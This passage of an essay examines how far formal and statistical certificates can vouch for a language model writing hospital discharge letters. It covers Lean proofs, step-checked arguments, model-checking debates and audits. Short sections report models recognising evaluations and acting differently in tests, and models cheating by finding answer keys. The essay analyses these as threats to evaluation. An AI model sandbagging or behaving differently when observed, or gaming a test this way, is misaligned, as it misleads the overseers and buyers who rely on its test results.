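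Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, call the two parts a statistical proposer and a deductive verifier. They prove that a "yes" from such a system is always correct, because it comes with a proof, while a "no" means only that the system ran out of attempts. If no program can decide which statements are provable, as is the case for ordinary mathematics, the system says "no" to infinitely many provable statements, however good the proposer is. If there were only finitely many such errors, adding a list of corrections to the system would produce a program that decides provability, which contradicts the assumption.

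The main example is a catalogue of more than seven hundred mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026. An unreleased model produced them from about four thousand problems. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof could have issues. A manuscript has its own guarantee only if Lean has accepted its proof and the formal statement matches the intended claim.

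A system can use Lean without Lean having checked the answer. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) specifies a Lean record that summarises several checks on a language model's output. Lean can verify that the label "certified" fits the record's other entries, for example that the list of unverified parts is empty. This step does not recalculate the results behind those entries, which have their own certificates.

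A generator may also learn to supply the evidence itself. *Models that prove their own correctness* (2025), by Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, discusses this idea, and *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) cites it among earlier work. A "self-proving" model must give an answer and prove to a fixed checking program that the answer is right. The model and the program may exchange several messages in an interactive proof, where a false claim has only a small chance of being accepted.

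A checker may need to do very little, as with the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A model gives 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, along with the numbers −3 and 7. The checker confirms that 21 divides both 1071 and 462 and that −3 × 1071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 must also divide this sum, which is 21, so no common divisor can be greater than 21. An answer that passes this check is correct for any pair of numbers and any model, even a dishonest one. How often a model supplies two numbers that pass is still a statistical question.

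No such test exists for most of a discharge letter. A program can recalculate a dose, but no formal statement defines what counts as a fair description of the patient's illness.

### Checking informal arguments step by step

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, try to keep the form of a proof where formalisation is not feasible. One language model solves a problem, and another rewrites the solution as a series of states, each listing what has been established so far. Every step between states must have a single justification (a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem) that accounts for every change.

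A step from x² = 3x to x = 3, for example, assumes that x is not zero. In ordinary prose, a reader may overlook that assumption. In Theoria, it must either be part of the earlier state or appear as a change that needs its own justification. Other language models judge the steps one by one, and the system certifies the answer only if every step passes. Another model can overrule objections it classifies as pedantic, and a failed solution may get a limited number of repairs before the system declines to answer.

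Saldivar and Slivinski drew 200 problems from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Technical failures and content filters removed 15. The system certified 105 of the remaining 185 and declined the other 80. Of the 105 certified answers, 96 (91.4 per cent) matched the official solutions.

The solver alone, with web search, got 155 of the 185 problems right (83.8 per cent). Certification cut the error rate from about 16 to 9 per cent, but the system declined 80 problems, and the solver had been right on 58 of them. On 65 graduate-level science questions from another collection, the system certified 34 answers, of which 33 were right, and declined 26 questions that the solver had got right. Organic chemistry was the hardest field to put into the required form.

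Checking each step did not make the certified answers more reliable than those picked by a much simpler method. Saldivar and Slivinski asked two strong language models to rate whole solutions and took the 105 highest-rated answers from each. The first model's set had 97 right answers and the second's had 98. But the methods made different mistakes. Of the 77 answers that both Theoria and the first model accepted, 74 were right.

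The step format showed a clearer benefit in a test with planted errors. Saldivar and Slivinski generated 95 faulty proofs and had the same model judge them either step by step or as a whole. It caught 90 step by step and 79 as a whole. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, where it caught 29 of 32 step by step and 20 as a whole. As Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted, the format made no difference for arithmetic mistakes, since a wrong number is as visible in prose as in a list of states.

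They also report that all 105 certified answers were correct under a more lenient grading, which accepts defensible disagreements with the official solution. The results from their own panel of four language models do not support this. Of the nine disputed cases, the panel consistently favored Theoria's answer in two and the official solution in one, and found six ambiguous.

Theoria's judges can be wrong, and no theorem limits how often, even though its certificates look like proofs. The 91.4 per cent is an observed frequency for a new process, "answers that Theoria certifies", which TPTND's trust rule could test like any other. The exact interval for 96 out of 105 is 0.84 to 0.96, so the rule would return Trust for a target of 0.95 and UTrust for 0.97. Unlike a frequency, an individual certificate gives the doctor a list of steps to read and dispute.

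### What each check buys

| Method | What is guaranteed | For which outputs | How often it abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | The class stays the same under small changes, with a 0.1% risk of error | Each certified picture | 12% with 100 noisy copies and 1% with 10,000, when it returns only a class |
| Conformal factuality | All remaining claims are true, at a chosen rate | The average over similar questions | Removes about half of the claims in biographies for a rate of 80% |
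| Coherent factuality | The remaining claims are true and supported, at a chosen rate | The average over similar questions | Removes about a fifth of the claims in mathematics for a rate of 90% |
| Certified majority | The answer is the model's most probable one, at a chosen error rate | Each question with a candidate named in advance | More often when the two leading answers are close |
| Generator with Lean | The formal statement has a proof | Each accepted proof | Whenever the generator finds no proof in time |
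| Self-proving model | The answer is correct, up to the checker's error | Each answer the checker accepts | Whenever the model fails to convince the checker |
| Theoria | Nothing beyond an observed 91% match with official solutions | The average over certified answers | 43% of expert problems |

The certificate for a system that may abstain needs two figures, because a firm can improve either one by making the other worse. The hospital should also ask which cases the system declines, because if they are mostly the difficult patients, the doctors still have to write the letters they most wanted help with.

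The hospital can combine several of these checks in one letter. A proof system could add up their error rates, as it does for the parts of any other system, if it records which rates are averages over patients.

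## What the checker of a certificate still has to believe

Suppose the firm sends the hospital its whole derivation, and the hospital's checker accepts every line. The checker would accept the same lines if the firm had never run the model, had run a different model, had picked an irrelevant target or had used a marker that cannot tell a good letter from a bad one. D'Asaro and colleagues touch on the first possibility in a remark about notation. They sometimes leave out the lines for single runs to keep their examples readable, but say they always assume someone carried those runs out properly.

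### Verdicts from somebody else's records

Researchers in statistical model checking have argued about whether a tester should reach verdicts from runs the tester did not request. In *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems*, Sen, Viswanathan and Agha (2004) had in mind large networks built from many vendors' equipment. Nobody can write down a complete model of such a network or, once it is in service, reset it to a chosen state to get another sample, so the analyst has only records of past operation.

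The method of Sen and colleagues tests whether a property holds with a probability of at least θ. It answers yes if the share of records with the property is θ or more, and no otherwise. It also reports a p-value, which is the probability of getting records at least this favourable to the answer if the answer were wrong. For properties that contain a second probability inside the first, the method may also answer "don't know". Sen and colleagues acknowledge that a tester who can order more runs can fix the error rates in advance, whereas their tool cannot guarantee any limit on the error, because the p-value depends on the records it receives.

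Younes replied a year later in *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems*. He had helped to invent the rival method with the indifference region, but he accepted that a test must sometimes rely on fixed records. He kept most of Sen and colleagues' procedure but objected to what they concluded from it. He pointed out that a p-value does not limit how often a procedure accepts something false, and that neither his version of the test nor theirs provides a useful limit of that kind.

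One of Younes's examples shows how little a verdict may mean. The question is whether a property has a probability of at least 0.01, and 5 of 501 records have it. Under Sen and colleagues' rule the answer is no, with a p-value of 0.614, because 5/501 is just below 0.01. Younes always picks the answer with the lower p-value, which here is yes, at 0.562. The verdicts are opposite, and with p-values this high, neither has any real support.

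Younes also criticised the reported speed of the method. Sen and colleagues had found it faster than the older one in some cases, at p-values of around 10⁻⁸. According to Younes, Sen told him that the team had chosen the sample sizes by hand after earlier trials. That isn't possible with a fixed set of records, and an analyst who is free to choose the sample sizes might as well use a sequential test.

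His most useful example for a buyer of certificates concerns missing results. A component switches on at a random time and must do so within 100 time units with a probability of at least 0.9. The true probability is 0.63. The analyst has 100 records, all of which end before time 50. The component has switched on in 39 of them, and the outcome of the other 61 is unknown. If the analyst drops the 61 unfinished records, the remaining 39 are all successes, the p-value is 0.016, and the component passes with apparent confidence.

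Dropping the unfinished records is a mistake because they are the ones in which the component was slow, not a random selection. Younes instead counts them first as failures and then as successes. The p-value for a pass can then be anywhere from 0.00003 to almost 1, so the records support no verdict.

The hospital could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its doctors have marked 50 of 100 letters and found 45 right. With a target of 0.9, the trust rule gives Trust for 45 out of 50. But anywhere from 45 to 95 of the full 100 letters could be right, and the rule requires at least 84, so at least 39 of the 50 unmarked letters would have to be right. That is doubtful if the doctors began with the short and simple letters. The derivation would contain 50 lines of marks and nothing about the other letters.

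Independence was also in dispute. When a record passes through a given state, Sen and colleagues treat the rest of the record as a fresh sample of what happens after that state. Younes objected that this is valid only if the future depends on the present state alone, which is a strong assumption about an unknown system. TPTND assumes even more, because it defines a process as something whose probabilities stay the same whatever has happened before.

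If this assumption fails, the pass rates can change greatly. Suppose the firm's hundred marks come from ten sessions of ten questions each and, as an extreme case, the model gets every question in a session right or every one wrong. The only possible passing score is then 90, from nine good sessions. A model with an accuracy of 0.7 passes 12 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent if the runs are independent. A model that matches the target of 0.9 passes only 39 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for independent runs. A careful reader of the derivation might notice the blocks of identical marks, but no rule requires the checker to look for them, and milder dependence would be hard to see.

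The two sides agreed on the practical advice. Younes calls the methods complementary and says that anyone who can run the system should do so and control the error rates. (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, in *On Statistical Model Checking of Stochastic Systems*, avoided sequential tests for another reason, which was that ordinary hypothesis tests suit parallel computing.) For those who cannot run the system, Younes explicitly assumes that an external source supplies representative records. For the hospital, that source is the seller.

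### Evidence that loses its force when someone passes it on

Philosophers of mathematics have discussed a simpler case of the same problem. The Miller-Rabin test checks whether a large odd number N is prime by picking a smaller number at random and doing a short calculation with it. If N is not prime, at least three quarters of the possible choices reveal this, so the chance that N passes with twenty random choices is at most (1/4)²⁰, which is less than one in a trillion. Yet mathematicians do not usually accept twenty passes as a proof that N is prime.

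In *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997), Don Fallis argued that mathematicians have no epistemic ground for rejecting probabilistic proofs, meaning no ground that has to do with how well the evidence supports the truth of the result. He argued that any feature that might disqualify these proofs is also present in some proofs that mathematicians accept. Long conventional proofs also carry a risk of error, and they contain mistakes far more often than once in a trillion. Mathematicians also accept proofs that a reader cannot survey step by step, such as those with gaps or those that rely on long computer calculations.

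Kenny Easwaran replied in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) that Fallis had overlooked transferability. A proof is transferable if a competent reader can become convinced by thinking through its steps, without taking the author's word for anything. A published Miller-Rabin test is not transferable, because the reader can repeat all twenty calculations but cannot see whether the author chose the twenty numbers at random. An author who wanted a non-prime to pass could look for numbers that fail to expose it and print only those. The printed page would look the same either way, so a suspicious reader has only poor evidence that the number is prime, even when an honest author has excellent evidence.

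The two arguments are compatible. Fallis considers how strong the evidence is for the person who has it, and Easwaran considers how much of that evidence reaches someone else. Easwaran's question matters more for a certificate, because someone other than its maker has to rely on it. The firm may have every reason to believe its own verdict. The hospital can check the steps from the ten marks to Trust, but it has to accept the marks on testimony.

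The reader of a primality test can recheck the result in a moment by drawing twenty new numbers. The hospital cannot recheck a certificate so easily, because new runs of the model cost money, require access and somebody to mark them, and may give a different verdict even if the firm was honest. Still, medicine routinely relies on testimony, and a doctor who reads a drug trial cannot repeat it either. The lack of transferability is no reason to ignore a certificate, but the hospital has to judge the firm's honesty and care as well as its logic.

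### The model in the test and the model in use

The derivation calls the tested model m, but nothing in it shows that m is the software the hospital will install. The firm may have updated the model since the test, or the hospital may give it different standing instructions. Even a small change, such as a date hidden in those instructions, can affect a model's test scores.

The inputs may change too. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) argues that the simulated mileage vehicle manufacturers cite has no technical value unless someone can explain how simulated miles correspond to real ones, with evidence that the simulation covers the relevant roads, traffic and weather. We can similarly ask whether the patients in a test of ten thousand letters are representative of those the system will encounter in use.

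Testing only the hardest cases may not show that a system can handle the rest. Sifakis reports that in simulation experiments, an AI driving system that copes with a complicated intersection can still fail when the tester removes some of the other cars. If language models behave like this, a hospital cannot infer from a good score on difficult patients that routine letters are safe. It has to test on the mixture of cases it actually sees.

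A model may also recognize a test and behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish evaluations from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Their measure was the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real interaction, which is 0.5 for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.83, and the human comparison group reached 0.92. Much more capable models have appeared since, so these figures describe an early stage.

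Recognising a test does no harm unless the model then behaves differently. To see how much harm it could do, suppose that a model is right 95 per cent of the time when it treats a question as a test and 70 per cent of the time otherwise. It recognises four out of five test questions and mistakes one in ten real questions for a test. Its accuracy in the test is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90,

which matches the firm's target exactly. Its accuracy in use is

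0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.725.

All the test runs are genuine and independent, and their marks are correct. More runs would only make the hospital more confident of the figure 0.90. In TPTND's terms, the firm has tested a different process from the one the hospital will use, even though the software is identical.

### A share of the population or a share of the applicants

In D'Asaro and colleagues' CV example, the target comes from the Italian population, about half of whom are women.

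Suppose only 20 per cent of the applicants for an engineering job are women, and the software ignores gender and everything connected with it. About 20 per cent of the people it shortlists will be women. The paper's test requires at least 10 women on a shortlist of 30, so this even-handed program gets the verdict UTrust about 94 per cent of the time.

A biased program can pass the test. If 80 of 100 applicants for a nursing job are women, and the software shortlists five women and five men, it has picked one woman in sixteen and one man in four, so a man's chances are four times as good as a woman's. But the shortlist is half female, so over many such shortlists the software would earn Trust against the population target.

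The share among applicants would be a better target for both jobs, but a test against it would not reveal whether the wording of the advertisement had discouraged women from applying. Neither target takes qualifications into account. Someone has to decide which kind of unfairness the test should detect, and that decision is partly legal and partly moral. The calculus can require an explicit target, as TPTND does, but it cannot justify the choice of target.

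The firm's target, "right with probability 0.9", also gives a misspelt street name and a tenfold overdose the same weight. If the hospital is mainly worried about overdoses, a derivation of Trust against this target doesn't address that worry, however many runs the firm makes.

### The marks

In June 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest because of the scoring, not chance.

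The effect on a trust verdict can be just as large. Say the firm makes 100 runs on a test with a target of 0.9. The model solves 78 problems honestly, fails 8 and gets the other 14 right by finding the answer key.

| Treatment of the 14 answers | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Right, since the answer is correct | 92 of 100 | Trust |
| Wrong, since the model did not solve the problem | 78 of 100 | UTrust |
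| Left out | 78 of 86 | Trust |

A checker would find the arithmetic correct in each case. If the model cheats mainly on problems it cannot solve, the compromise of leaving the answers out has the same fault as dropping Younes's unfinished records.

Simple mistakes in marking are easier to analyse. Younes gives a formula for a tester who sees a possibly wrong mark instead of the true result. If the marker rejects at most a share α of the right answers and accepts at most a share β of the wrong ones, the probability q that an answer gets the mark "right" satisfies

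p(1 − α) ≤ q ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − β),

where p is the true accuracy. The second inequality gives a lower limit for p:

p ≥ 1 − (1 − q)/(1 − β).

If the marker accepts an answer with probability q = 0.9, and accepts at most 5 per cent of wrong answers, the true accuracy p is at least 0.895. If it may accept up to half of the wrong answers, the lower bound drops to 0.8. More runs do not close the gap between q and p, because the observed acceptance frequency approaches q.

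Younes needed this formula for properties that contain a second probability, where an inner test decides whether each record counts as a success. Sen and colleagues had used the p-value of the inner test as its error rate, and his objection was most damaging here. A hospital that uses a language model as its marker can make a similar mistake by inferring the model's error rate from the "95 per cent confident" it attaches to its marks. To find α and β, someone has to compare its marks with better ones, probably from doctors, which requires another statistical test with its own assumptions.

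Sifakis doubts that better marks are always available for comparison. He distinguishes technical systems, such as chess programs, where a mathematical condition on the input and output defines correctness, from non-technical ones, such as language models, where people have to interpret the output. He concludes that test results for language models are necessarily subjective, except on plain facts that people can confirm without ambiguity, such as that Paris is the capital of France. He thinks that results for properties such as fairness or freedom from bias have no objective value.

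Results that depend on human marking still carry information. If two doctors mark the same hundred letters without consulting each other and agree on 95 of them, that figure is as objective as any other count. A certificate based on such results can be sound, but its verdict is only about answers "marked right". A reader who takes it to mean "the letters are good" adds a judgement that the derivation doesn't contain. That judgement is small for a line that states a dose and large for a paragraph that sums up a patient's condition.

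### Claim, artefact and verdict

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026), written in response to OpenAI's catalogue of mathematical manuscripts, describes this problem in general terms. It divides a check into a claim, an artefact and a verdict. The claim is what the author states in words. The artefact is what the tool works on, such as a formal theorem or a statistical script. The verdict is the tool's result. A reliable tool ensures that the verdict is correct for the artefact, but not that the artefact matches the claim.

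In the running example, the claim is that the model writes correct letters for nine in ten of the hospital's patients. The artefact is a derivation with ten marks and the number 0.9, and the verdict is Trust. The checker guarantees that the verdict follows from the artefact, but not that the ten marks have anything to do with the hospital's patients, which is a question about the first gap.

That gap exists even in pure mathematics, where nobody has to collect data. Eigner and colleagues cite work by Bastounis and others on a published Lean proof in which one estimate used a different number of derivatives from the original text. Lean accepted the estimate because the altered statement was also provable. Bastounis and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always detect an unfaithful translation. Eigner and colleagues add that in statistics, the script may use a different test, sample, exclusion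 rule or correction from the one the paper describes.

They also warn against counting agreement between tools as evidence, because two AI systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree. One checker is enough to show that the arithmetic in the firm's derivation is right. Having ten independent checkers accept it does not make it any more likely that the firm tested the right model on the right patients.

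Eigner and colleagues propose an audit in which a person settles the questions that no tool can. The person first fixes the exact claim, so that nobody can replace it with an easier one. The audit splits ambiguous claims into separate readings. In a small trial on two mathematical claims, one claim had two readings, and the tools proved one and refuted the other. The audit also translates each artefact back into plain language and compares the result with the claim. For the firm's derivation, the translation might be "in ten runs of something called m, something called right occurred seven times, and 0.9 lies in the interval", which shows how much of the original claim is missing.

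The auditor also changes one item at a time and repeats the check. If the result stays the same when it should change, the artefact did not use that item. The firm's derivation does use the marks, since changing a single right answer to a wrong one reverses the verdict. But if the auditor kept the same marks and replaced the ten patients with ten others, the model with another model, or the marker with a coin toss, the verdict would stay the same, because the derivation doesn't contain the patients, the model or the marker.

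Eigner and colleagues have a rule that nobody may call a statistical result a proof. D'Asaro and colleagues would break it by speaking of a certificate in the form of a proof. They can fairly reply that the derivation does prove that a certain test on certain numbers has a certain result. The rule still makes sense for documents that people outside logic will read, because a hospital manager who sees the word "proof" is likely to think it applies to the letters rather than the arithmetic.

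### What a derivation brings into the open

A defender of formal certificates can point out that an informal report depends on all the same assumptions. A firm that writes "our model is 90 per cent accurate" in a brochure also relies on genuine runs, a suitable target and a sound marker. But a derivation would let a reader find the assumptions and dispute them one by one.

*Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) develops this idea for a system that compares patents with products. A machine-learning component estimates how well each element of a patent claim matches the product. Lean then certifies calculations based on these scores, such as how much of the claim the product covers. Koomullil, who works for a company in this field, draws an explicit trust boundary between the two parts, so the guarantee covers only the steps after the scores. He compares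 the formal part to a verified calculator, which always adds correctly but cannot check whether the user has typed in the right figures.

The system also has to keep hidden assumptions out of certificates. In Lean, an author can write the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and the kernel will accept the result. Koomullil's procedure therefore lists every axiom a certificate depends on and rejects the certificate if the list contains anything other than three standard ones. A table in his paper shows which results Lean has checked and which have only an informal argument, as many of the theorems about the algorithms do. The only case study uses an invented patent claim, so nobody yet knows whether the scores would be good enough for real disputes.

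A list like this for the firm's derivation would include only some of the assumptions the hospital needs to examine.

| What the hospital has to believe | What it can find in the derivation |
|---|---|
| The firm made the runs | One line for each run |
| The firm left no runs out | Nothing |
| The runs were independent | Nothing, because independence is part of the definition of a process |
| The tested model behaves like the installed one | The name m |
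| The target is suitable | The number 0.9, without a reason |
| The marker is sound | The labels "right" and "wrong" |

The defence is only partly correct for TPTND. Under the calculus, the firm must state its target and its marks, which it could leave out of a brochure. But the derivation, like the brochure, includes nothing about missing runs or the marker. This omission may be worse in a derivation, since a reader could take a formal document to be complete. The hospital would learn more from a thorough informal report that describes the sampling, the exclusions and the marking than from the derivation alone.

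Where an assumption does appear as a line, though, the hospital can change it and rerun the check, which prose rarely allows. Suppose the firm has also sent the ten answers, and the hospital's doctors reread them and decide that one of the seven letters marked "right" omits a drug allergy. They can change the mark on that line, run the checker again and get UTrust, without arguing about the report as a whole.
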